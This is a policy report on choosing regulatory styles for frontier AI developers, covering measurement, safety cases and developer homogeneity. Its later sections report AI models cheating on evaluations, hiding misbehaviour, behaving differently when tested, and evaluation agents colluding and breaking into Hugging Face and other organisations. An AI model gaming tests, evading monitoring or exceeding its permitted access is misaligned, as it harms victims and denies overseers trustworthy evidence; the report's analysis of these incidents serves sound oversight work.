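# Choosing prescriptive, performance-based or process regulation for frontier AI developers

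## The regulatory styles and how to tell them apart

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability then available. People can use a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, for many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. For a government, the severity of the harm their models might do sets these companies apart. Toner and Fist (2023), in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, reported a fear among researchers that models not much more capable than those of 2023 could help people carry out cyber, chemical or biological attacks, or could copy themselves and do damage on their own. Discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs are also harms of AI, but they do not come mainly from the most advanced systems, so rules for frontier developers would miss most of them.

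To prevent severe harms by law, a government can tell developers what to do (prescriptive regulation), set a result they must reach and leave the method to them (performance-based regulation), or require them to analyse and manage the risk themselves (process regulation). Regulators and scholars use many other names for these styles, some of them misleading.

### Planning, acting and output

The three-way division comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which splits the work of any organisation into planning, acting and output. A firm's output includes the goods it sells and its effects on society, such as dirty air or injured workers. These effects are the regulated output, which every rule ultimately aims to change. A regulator can intervene at any of the three stages, because a change in how a firm plans or acts should also change its effects on society.

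Prescriptive regulation, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based, applies at the acting stage. It specifies the equipment a firm must install or the steps it must follow. Performance-based regulation applies at the output stage. It specifies what the firm must achieve or avoid and lets the firm choose how. Pollution taxes and tradable permits also belong in this category, because the regulator still has to measure emissions. Process regulation, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based, applies at the planning stage. It requires the firm to study its own hazards, decide on controls and write procedures. The rule specifies what a plan must contain and leaves its conclusions to the firm.

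Meat processing shows how the three styles differ. US inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which does little to detect bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture added a process rule called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). Each plant must list the hazards at every stage of its production, find the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor the limits, correct any breach and keep records. The department gives examples of hazards but lets the plant choose the limits and the technology. A prescriptive rule for the same plant might fix a cooking temperature, and a performance standard might cap the bacteria in the meat it ships. HACCP also has a performance element, since a plant that ships contaminated food can be in violation regardless of its plan.

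### Means or ends, micro or macro

A limit on chimney emissions and a general duty not to hurt anyone both concern results, but an inspector could hardly enforce them in the same way. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) draws a finer distinction. The federal pipeline regulator had asked a committee of the US National Academies to compare prescriptive with performance-based rules. The committee soon had trouble with the terms, because people who briefed it described the same regulations as risk-based, goal-based, principle-based, management-based and performance-based.

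So the committee dropped the labels and sorted commands by whether they require an action (means) or a result (ends), and whether they target one contributor to the harm (micro) or the whole problem (macro). US car-safety standards are micro because each covers one factor in crashes, such as brakes or lights. The same agency's fuel-economy rules are macro because they set an average for a carmaker's whole fleet and don't regulate the weight or engine size of each car. Combining the two distinctions gives four types, shown here with some of the committee's examples.

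| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | **Micro-means** (prescriptive): install a particular type of valve; inspect equipment at a set interval | **Micro-ends** (performance-based): keep sulphur dioxide emissions under a limit; show that everyone can leave a building in a set time |
| Macro | **Macro-means** (process): analyse threats and risks; set up, carry out and revise a safety management programme | **Macro-ends** (general duty or liability): keep the workplace free from recognised hazards; avoid a transport accident |

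The line between micro and macro can be hard to draw because it depends on what one takes the ultimate problem to be. A cap on sulphur dioxide is micro if the concern is the damage the gas does to health, but macro if the concern is only the gas itself. The distinction is useful for frontier AI, where capability evaluations test what a model can do. Their scores are measurable proxies for harms that nobody can measure directly, so a rule that sets a maximum score is micro-ends, while liability for an actual attack is macro-ends.

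The pipeline regulator most wanted to understand the macro-means cell, which contains rules that require a management system. These rules are macro because they direct a firm's managers to the overall risk of catastrophe, whatever its source. They are means because they require the firm to assess risks, choose controls, train staff, audit and revise the system, but not to achieve a particular safety result. An operator can therefore have an accident despite complying fully, or be in breach because of poor risk analysis even if its safety record is clean.

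Yet the pipeline regulator and the US offshore regulator both called their own management rules performance-based. Many committee members began the study wrongly believing that such rules demanded safety outcomes. The committee guesses that the label is used because management rules, like true performance standards, let firms choose their methods, and because the word "performance" helps a policy win acceptance. People who hear "performance-based" will suppose that the regulator holds firms to a measurable level of safety, when it holds them to planning well and carrying out their plans. In ordinary English these rules are prescriptive, because a firm must do the risk analysis even though it can choose its own valves.

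The term "guardrails" blurs the types in a different way. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) use it for both micro types, rules that require a specific action and rules that require a specific result. One of their examples is a provision of the EU's AI Act on the statistical properties of training data. For AI, they prefer process regulation, which they call a leash. Whether they are right about frontier developers depends on how cheaply a regulator can measure the harm and how similar the firms are.

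### One goal written four ways

A legislature that wants to keep frontier models from helping anyone make a biological weapon could write that goal into any of the four types of regulation. The example wordings below follow the pattern of the committee's table, and none comes from an existing law.

| Style | What the rule might say | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive (micro-means) | Remove every document on the government's list from the training data, and run the approved filter on all users' requests. | Data records; whether the filter is installed and switched on |
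| Performance-based (micro-ends) | Do not release a model that, with its safeguards on, scores above a set level on a named test of help with biological weapons. | The score, preferably by running the test again |
| Process (macro-means) | Work out how your models could help someone make a biological weapon; choose controls, write them into a plan, follow it, and revise it when the model or the evidence changes. | The quality of the analysis; whether logs, staff and systems match the plan |
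| General duty of care (macro-ends) | Take reasonable care that your models do not help anyone make a biological weapon. | Beforehand, only dangers that people already recognise; after an incident, whether the developer took reasonable care |

The prescriptive version is the easiest to inspect, because the inspector only has to check whether the filter is running. But the model can still help even when the developer complies. Coglianese and Crum describe the same failure in rules against discrimination, where a ban on racial variables does not stop a model from learning to discriminate by zip code. Similarly, removing listed papers from the training data would not stop the model from using whatever it could piece together from the rest.

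Under the performance standard, the developer may filter data, train the model to refuse, screen its users or do something nobody has thought of yet. The regulator cannot wait until there are weapons to count, so it has to rely on the test as a proxy, and a model that passes a poor test may still be dangerous. If only one technique allows a model to meet the standard, the standard prescribes that technique in practice, and the Transportation Research Board committee heard people call such standards prescriptive.

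The process duty requires the most judgment from the inspector. If an analysis considers untrained users but leaves out trained biologists, only an inspector who knows the subject will notice the omission. Agencies may lack the expertise to review plans that differ from firm to firm, and the committee counts this among the main drawbacks of process regulation. An inspector who cannot judge the analysis may check only that the document exists.

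Regulators can enforce a general duty before anyone is injured. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act, for example, requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards", and an inspector can find a hazard before it hurts anyone. Under a duty of reasonable care, liability depends on the developer's conduct as well as the result, while the purest macro-ends rule would make the developer liable however careful it had been. In either case, much of the pressure on the firm comes from the prospect of a penalty, and that pressure is weak where managers think an accident will never happen or where bankruptcy caps what the firm can lose. The committee thinks liability after the event may be unacceptable as the only control when the harm could be catastrophic, as it clearly could be in a biological attack.

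A legislature can combine these types, and every regime the committee studied combined several. A single rule can also mix them, for example by requiring protective equipment (means) that has passed a fire test (ends). An AI law could require a filter and set the share of dangerous test requests it must block.

Which of the four types a disclosure duty belongs to depends on its purpose. Under the Transportation Research Board scheme, a reporting duty is micro-means if it is meant to inform someone outside the firm, and macro-means if it is meant to make managers confront the risk they create. Coglianese and Lazer similarly treat disclosure that aims to change managers' behaviour as an elementary form of process regulation. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, proposed a registry for large AI models, and Toner and Fist listed what developers could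 have to report to it, including the computing power behind a model, its test results and the developer's risk practices. The registry was mainly for the government's benefit, so it counts as prescriptive regulation, though a developer that has to report its risk practices every year may well start to improve them.

### Specificity and scope are separate choices

A regulatory style determines what kind of thing a rule requires, but not how specific the rule is. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from high-level principles to specific rules. One of its principles is that AI systems should be safe and secure. One of its rules is that developers must fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's judgments of a model's answers steer its behaviour. Specific rules give firms more certainty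 and are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles, but they go out of date faster and encourage box-ticking.

In that pair of examples, the principle is a vague command about ends and the rule is an exact command about means, but principles don't always go with ends or rules with means. "Use appropriate filters" is prescriptive but vague. The chemical-safety rule that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted in 1992 is process regulation, and parts of it are exact. Firms must certify their operating procedures every year and provide for compliance audits every three years.

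Confusing the choice of style with the choice of how much detail to specify leads to muddled criticism. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) classes the EU's AI Act as process and standards-based regulation, and criticises it partly for specifying governance and oversight processes in too much detail. A drafter could meet that complaint with shorter duties in the same style. Advice about detail can also be mistaken for advice about style. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules over time. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) draws on them to recommend principles-based requirements for Britain that are not too prescriptive about method. This may be good advice, but it does not pick a style beyond warning against early prescription, since "manage your risks responsibly" and "cause no catastrophe" are both principles,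 and an inspector would enforce them quite differently.

Regulators also have to decide whether a rule applies to a model, a use of a model, or a company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the design problem as, roughly, deciding which entities must comply with which obligations, usually by setting thresholds. As of January 2025, most AI-specific thresholds were based on the number of computing operations used to train a model. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 used a training cost threshold of $100 million. Regulators also have to choose what "frontier" means. Toner and Fist distinguish models at the current cutting edge, which change as the field advances, from models above a fixed level of risk, which would eventually include many old ones.

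The AI Act sets one group of duties for developers of general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems, and it covers those who deploy AI as well as those who build it. This split leaves gaps. For example, a developer must document the known biases in its training data, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that the developer probably cannot predict how the risks of a bank using the model in Frankfurt will differ from those of the same bank using it in London.

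Any style can in principle apply to a model, a use or a company, though not equally well. Coglianese and Crum suggest it would be reasonable to hold AI-assisted car brakes to the standard test for any brakes. That test is a performance standard applied to a use. They expect such tests to be harder to apply to general-purpose models because their uses vary so much.

### Where a safety case falls

A safety case is a document in which a firm argues, step by step and from evidence, that using one of its systems under stated conditions is safe enough. In a safety-case regime, the law requires a firm to produce a safety case and then operate by it. Usually a regulator must accept the case first.

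The Transportation Research Board lists safety-case regulation under macro-means, and the main example, British offshore oil and gas, fits that category fairly well. The operator must satisfy the regulator that it used sound methods to identify hazards and choose controls, and an accident is not in itself a breach. British safety law also sets something closer to an end, the ALARP standard ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires a firm to reduce risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The safety-case regulations themselves set no figure for acceptable risk.

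Some proposals for AI focus more on ends. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and Krueger (2024) propose requiring developers to present evidence that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds that a regulator sets. Because a threshold specifies a result, such a regime would regulate ends, at least on paper. Provisionally, then, a safety-case regime is process regulation to which a legislature can attach a performance standard, and the standard will only be effective if somebody can measure the risk well enough to tell whether a developer meets it.

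## Checking whether the harm can be measured

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer say the choice between the styles depends on two facts, one of which is how much it costs the government to measure the regulated output. Where a regulator can cheaply measure the output, or a proxy that tracks it closely, performance standards generally cost less than prescriptive rules because each firm can look for its own cheapest method, but this advantage shrinks as measurement gets harder.

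A regulator can find out where it stands by asking four questions in order:

1. What is the regulated output? The answer should name the harm, such as deaths from a weapon that a model helped someone make, and not a test that happens to exist.
2. Can anyone observe that harm while there is still time to prevent a disaster?
3. If not, is there a proxy that rises and falls with it?
4. Could a firm do well on the measure without reducing the harm?

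The first three restate Coglianese and Lazer's condition step by step. The last comes from experience with emissions tests, which engine makers have beaten more than once.

Carbon dioxide emissions are easy to measure because, as Coglianese and Lazer note, a regulator can calculate them from what a plant burns, without a detector in the chimney. The plant can hardly lower that figure without burning less fuel, unless it falsifies its records. Contamination in meat is harder to regulate. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes how US inspectors collect samples and enforce limits on salmonella, which the government could set for different foods because it had rigorous studies of the pathogen. It had no such data for *E. coli*. Plants must still test for *E. coli*, but inspectors check only that they do the tests and don't enforce a standard for the results.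 An AI regulator could likewise require a test long before it knows enough to enforce a score.

### Why a clean record proves little

The distinctive harms frontier developers could cause are catastrophes, and a regulator can't wait for those to happen in order to measure them. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead's *Performance-Based Regulation* (2004) summarises a 2002 Washington workshop organised by Harvard's Regulatory Policy Program for academic researchers and officials from a dozen US agencies. Many participants agreed that performance standards work well when regulators can measure and verify actual performance. Several said that regulators have to predict performance instead for rare disasters such as tanker spills and nuclear accidents.

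If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. To derive this, suppose that every trial has the same probability of failure, *p*, and that no trial affects another. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the highest *p* for which this chance is at least 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

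| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a developer that sees one failure in its first 30,000 trials needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

If each trial is one year of the whole industry's operation, there are far too few trials to measure the risk. Ten years without a catastrophe are compatible with a one-in-four chance of a catastrophe every year. When a trial is a single request to a chatbot, a developer can run 30,000 of them automatically, enough to test for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But that rate may not be low enough, because a model that receives a million dangerous requests a year could still comply with 100 of them.

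The bigger problem is that real users' attempts aren't independent trials, because someone who wants to misuse a model learns from each refusal and rewords the request. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse it and post it for others to copy. If only one request in ten million would hit a weakness by chance, a random sample of 30,000 requests would almost certainly miss it. The developer could then honestly report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, even though the rate is close to 100% for anyone who knows the wording.

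Test sets can also contain fewer independent trials than they seem to. If a developer writes 300 variations on each of 100 ideas, and the model treats all variations on an idea alike, the developer has run 100 trials rather than 30,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%. Instead, a developer can pay skilled people to look for weaknesses. If they find none in 500 hours, the regulator learns something about how hard the model is to break, but can't turn that into a failure rate for a public that includes people with more time.

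### Near misses and predictions

Near misses, in which a safeguard fails but no disaster follows, are more common than disasters, so a regulator can count them. Each one also shows which control needs repair. May reports that the US nuclear regulator, for example, tracks unplanned reactor shutdowns and the unavailability of safety systems.

But to estimate the probability of a disaster from near misses, the regulator would have to know what share of near misses become disasters. The 3/*n* rule applies here too, so fifty near misses without a disaster show only that the share is probably below 6%. The Transportation Research Board committee warned that trends in incident reports may not help a regulator concerned mainly with catastrophe. Offshore accident statistics have the same problem.

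A falling count is ambiguous as well, since firms may be having fewer near misses or reporting fewer. With AI, the count may also fall because models have learned to evade detection. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. From its own observations and incidents that OpenAI shared, METR concluded that the model was prone to cheating and concealing misbehaviour. It was partly reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported the behaviour. If future models showed much less of it, METR could become more worried, because they might be hiding it better.

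The remaining option is to predict the harm. Engineers can model how a building would burn, and nuclear regulators use calculated probabilities of reactor accidents. According to Coglianese and colleagues, participants in the Harvard workshop saw several weaknesses in such models. No simulation covers every scenario, and a fire model needs assumptions about how people react to an alarm. One participant feared "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its own model as favourably as possible. Others replied that formal risk assessment is most valuable when data are scarce, because the agency has to decide under uncertainty anyway. This is a fair point, but a calculated risk is a weak basis for a legal limit if the firm supplies the assumptions and nobody can check them against events.

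### Capability evaluations as proxies

Capability evaluations are a good proxy for harm from frontier AI only if their scores rise and fall with that harm. Coglianese and colleagues point out that regulators need to know how emissions affect health before they can choose the best emissions limit, and that they sometimes have a poor understanding of this. The equivalent for AI would be a curve that relates a score on a biology test to the number of extra attacks. Nobody can draw this curve because there are no such attacks to count. A model with a high score may lead to no attacks if the developer's safeguards hold or if nobody with a laboratory wants to carry one out.

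Even the score may be uncertain. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same software setup. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated those attempts.

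| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given; far outside the range the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. If a law had capped the time horizon at 50 hours, Sol would have complied under the standard method and broken the law under either of the others. METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, but it based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and that the public should not mistake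 the arrangement for formal oversight.

OpenAI gave up on two coding benchmarks in 2026, even though coding should be among the easier skills to test because a computer can run the answer. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that experts had already screened for faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Most of the faulty problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, because the tests required one particular way of writing the code or checked for features the problem never mentioned.

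OpenAI also checked three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for signs that they had seen the problems in training. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Faulty tests lower a score and memorised answers raise it, so a reader could not tell whether the score was too high or too low.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. By July it had audited that benchmark too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Frontier models' pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten percentage points of the latest score came from broken ones. OpenAI uses evaluations like these in safety and release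 decisions, and it acknowledges that flawed ones can misrepresent a safety case. A test of a model's ability to help with biological weapons will be harder to validate than either benchmark, because nobody can responsibly carry out the model's instructions to see whether they work.

A sound test can still mislead if the model behaves differently under test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier language models can often recognise an evaluation. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that this recognition affects behaviour. According to a summary of the experiment in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), the researchers observed more covert behaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they introduced reasoning about being in an evaluation. Some of the good behaviour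 that evaluators see is therefore a response to the evaluation. Li and colleagues have built a tool that measures how easily models detect a given benchmark, which would at least let a regulator avoid the most recognisable ones.

### Passing the test and polluting on the road

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that apparently detected laboratory emissions equipment. For nearly seven years, the cars met the US limit in the laboratory but emitted more than 40 times the allowed pollution on the road, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. The US Environmental Protection Agency had seen a similar case in the 1990s, when makers of heavy truck engines programmed them to pass at the speeds and loads that the agency tested. After some time on the open road, the engines switched to a fuel-saving mode, and trucks emitted more than a million excess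 tons of nitrogen oxides. The makers denied that they had broken the law, and the agency settled with them.

The law expressly banned "defeat devices", but the laboratory test couldn't detect one. Regulators learned of Volkswagen's deception only because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road, as The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* recounts.

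A ban on defeat devices would achieve even less for AI, because a model may learn to recognise evaluations without anyone at the developer intending it, whereas someone had to write Volkswagen's software. The road test is a better precedent, and its equivalent for a frontier model is to watch what the model does in ordinary use, including use inside the company. METR thinks no conventional test before release can establish whether models are merely getting better at evading a developer's monitoring, because that would require an evaluator to have deep access to the developer's internal systems.

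Monitoring in use is also limited because it detects harm only once the harm has begun. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, as it explained in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated separately and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the evaluation scored them.

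Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

A law against breaking into other people's computers is easy to apply to such events afterwards, when there are victims and records. But a regulator enforcing a limit on actual break-ins at Hugging Face would have had nothing to measure on 10 July. Late detection may be tolerable for intrusions of this size, because the developer can stop the agents and repair its controls before the next attempt. It doesn't help with irreversible harm, such as the release of a pathogen. These cases also show that an evaluation can cause harm, so a law that requires more testing must also require containment.

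### Who checks the result

New Zealand's performance-based building rules failed for a different reason. The Building Act 1991 set broad objectives for buildings and left the methods to builders. Local councils or private certifiers could approve the work, and the Act did not specify inspections during construction. May reports that builders used new kinds of cladding that let in water, and that the damage began to show in the mid-1990s. When he wrote, estimates of the number of affected homes ran as high as 18,000. The Regulatory Review later put the number of leaky and mouldy buildings at up to nearly 90,000.

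Water coming through a wall is easy to see, so the harm was measurable in principle. But one of the inquiries found that the rules had no performance objective for the provision of shelter and too little detail about moisture from outside, so the government had not properly defined the output it wanted. Many certifiers also lacked the training to judge unfamiliar materials. Property developers could choose between the council and a private certifier, and could build where the authorities were lenient, which led to what May calls a race to the bottom.

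May does not blame performance standards themselves. Similar cladding caused trouble in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes. Vancouver stopped using the cladding until Canada updated the requirements, whereas New Zealand let the problem grow into a crisis. Both official inquiries criticised how the system worked but still supported performance-based rules. His argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but a prescriptive code would at least have given a poorly trained certifier something he could check. The same risk exists for AI if the law lets a developer choose and pay its own evaluator, since the developer can look for a lenient one.

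In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) concludes from cases like these that performance standards can work poorly and even create new problems, especially when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. He also finds that the case for their superiority is largely theoretical, with little empirical research behind it. He would keep performance standards as an option, but wants regulators to compare each option by how they would enforce it and how firms might respond.

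### What an imperfect measure is good for

A regulator can measure some narrower outputs of a frontier developer well. One is the refusal rate, the share of dangerous requests in a fixed test set that the model declines. If the regulator draws 1,000 requests at random from a larger pool and the model refuses 990, the failure rate for the whole pool is between about 0.5% and 1.8%, with 95% confidence. Another tester can repeat the count. A regulator can also measure the share of known attacks that a filter blocks, how long a developer takes to fix a reported weakness, and how long it takes to report an incident.

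These numbers describe the developer's controls but give little information about the harm that gets past them. A refusal rate holds only for requests like those in the pool, including in their wording. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the phrasing of a user's input substantially changed how models behaved. The regulator also has to keep the test set secret and replace it from time to time, or the requests will end up in training data, as the SWE-bench problems did.

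A legal minimum for refusals could have side effects too. A model that refused every biology question would meet the minimum but be useless to doctors. Coglianese calls this failure tunnel vision and illustrates it with medicine bottles in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. US regulators required containers that children could not open. Many adults also struggled to open them, so some left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Years later, regulators wrote a standard that required both child resistance and adult access. An AI regulator could likewise pair the refusal test with a test of how often the model answers legitimate questions.

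Defenders of performance standards can accept these objections and still want a numerical limit in law. Montgomery and McLaughlin offer principles for deciding when performance standards are preferable to design standards and for avoiding pitfalls in writing performance standards. They use the US rail and aviation regulators to show how an agency can make the switch. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, by Özcan, finds that government agencies commonly define an acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. Firms must then show that their products are safe enough, usually by testing for predefined conditions, and inspectors keep checking. AI developers, by contrast, mostly govern themselves. Governments have set limits in nuclear energy and aviation even though the risk of rare disasters is hard to measure there too.

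An imperfect number also gives outsiders something to check. Volkswagen cheated on its emissions test, but because the law set a numerical limit, road measurements of two cars could show that they exceeded it, and the company later faced a $14.7 billion judgment. Without a figure, a regulator may not notice how little it knows. Some participants in the Harvard workshop called prescriptive rules a "fig leaf", according to Coglianese and colleagues, because nobody may know what level of safety the required equipment achieves. On this view, trying to write a performance standard is worthwhile even if the regulator chooses another style, because the regulator has to state what it wants and what it cannot measure.

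The defence is convincing for measures that an outsider can repeat under real conditions. It is much weaker when a developer needs only a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation to release a model. The model may score low because it recognised the test, or because the testers did not find the right way to ask. A high score is stronger evidence, since a model that gives dangerous help in a test can probably give it elsewhere, unless it cheated or had memorised the answers. A regulator can therefore use a high score to trigger stricter duties, and accept some false alarms, but it should not treat a low score as proof that the model is safe.

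## Checking how alike the developers are, and for how long

A regulator that cannot measure the harm might instead tell every developer which precautions to take. Whether that will work depends on homogeneity, the other factor in Coglianese and Lazer's theory. *Management-Based Regulation* defines a sector as homogeneous if most of its firms have similar operations at a given time and their technology tends to stay the same over time. A sector can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

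When the US Food and Drug Administration wrote safety rules for fruit juice, it noted that even makers of comparable products differed in their ingredients, processing techniques and factories. If the agency had fixed one treatment for all of them, it would have demanded too much of some plants and too little of others. To avoid both mistakes, it would have had to know each plant's hazards about as well as the owner did.

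Change over time causes similar problems even if all the firms are identical. A device may be the best available when an agency requires it and a poor choice five years later. Firms must still use it, and they have little reason to look for something better because switching to it would not count as compliance.

Both problems can affect a rule for frontier AI, such as one that requires an approved filter on all users' requests. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply. But if a company publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download them and run the model without the filter. Even on a company's own servers, a filter that the government approved for short chats may be of little use once the model works alone for hours.

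### Coglianese and Crum's case against fixed rules

Coglianese and Crum think that AI fails both conditions. They argue that regulation works by generalising, so it depends on a fairly stable class of products whose problems have causes that people understand reasonably well. AI tools range from skin-cancer detectors to film recommenders and chatbots. Developers also design neural networks and prepare training data in different ways, and small changes in training can change the results greatly. Developers then keep modifying their tools or giving them new data. When something goes wrong, the cause may lie in the hardware, the software, the data or the training. Coglianese and Crum conclude that a fixed set of design standards, or even a uniform set of performance tests, is unrealistic for AI overall.

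For AI overall, this is hard to dispute. The harms they describe include a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, social media feeds that showed a 14-year-old girl material about suicide, and an experimental hiring tool that favoured men. No single technical rule could have prevented all of these. Coglianese had made a similar argument in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, where he called the diversity of uses one of the most important sources of variety and gave the examples of social media platforms, hospitals, credit card companies, airlines, online retailers and political campaigns. He also pointed to the many kinds of algorithm, such as decision trees and random forests.

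Much of this variety disappears if a rule covers only frontier developers. They all train large neural networks, and there are few of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of US firms at five to ten. By contrast, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's chemical-safety rule covers more than 25,000 facilities, according to Coglianese and Lazer. Frontier developers also copy each other. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason before it answers. By July 2025, basically all the other frontier companies had replicated the approach, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, who name Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

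The diversity of uses still matters, because the same general-purpose model can help a chemist, a novelist and a burglar. A rule that lists dangerous uses and prescribes a precaution for each will be incomplete however few developers there are. Coglianese and Crum's argument is therefore strong against detailed rules on what a model may do for its users, but much weaker against rules on how a handful of companies guard their models and computers.

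### Where current developers differ

Developers are most alike in how they train their models. In outline, they all start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, and then do post-training, which now includes a good deal of reinforcement learning. The amount of computing power they use varies widely.

The developers differ more in whether they publish weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The models below come from its data to June 2026.

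| Developer | Model | Index score | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | The company |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | The company |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | The company |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | The company |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | The company |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | Anyone who downloads them |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | Anyone who downloads them |
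| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | Anyone who downloads them |

Some companies do both. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models but have published those of weaker ones.

How alike the developers are depends on where a legislature draws the frontier. Every model that has led the index since 2023 was American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. This year, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A law that covers only the current leaders would apply to a fairly uniform group of American companies that do not release their weights. If it also covers companies a few months behind, it will need different rules for open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw or monitor after release.

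Internal use is harder to compare because each company chooses its own measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe frontier developers as eager to automate large parts of AI research. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) to have an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. Both companies are clearly moving toward more automation, but a regulator could not tell from these statements which one relies more on its models. It would have to define a common measure before setting a limit.

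Developers have similar security needs until they release a model, because all of them have to stop outsiders from stealing or altering it while it is unfinished. After release, a duty to keep the weights secret makes sense for Anthropic but not for Moonshot, which publishes its weights. At least OpenAI and Anthropic also share the problem of containing models during tests, since models from both companies broke into other organisations' systems during evaluations this year.

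Published safety frameworks are similar in outline but differ in detail. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by how dangerous their capabilities are, and in September 2026 the company placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is now built on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. A law could require both companies to have a framework, but if it prescribed the structure of one, the other company would have to rewrite its own.

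### Seventeen new leaders in 28 months

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes at the top through June 2026. According to Epoch AI, the median leader since GPT-4 has held the top spot for about seven weeks. A statute that named the leading model, or based its requirements on what that model could do, would usually be out of date before a legislature could amend it.

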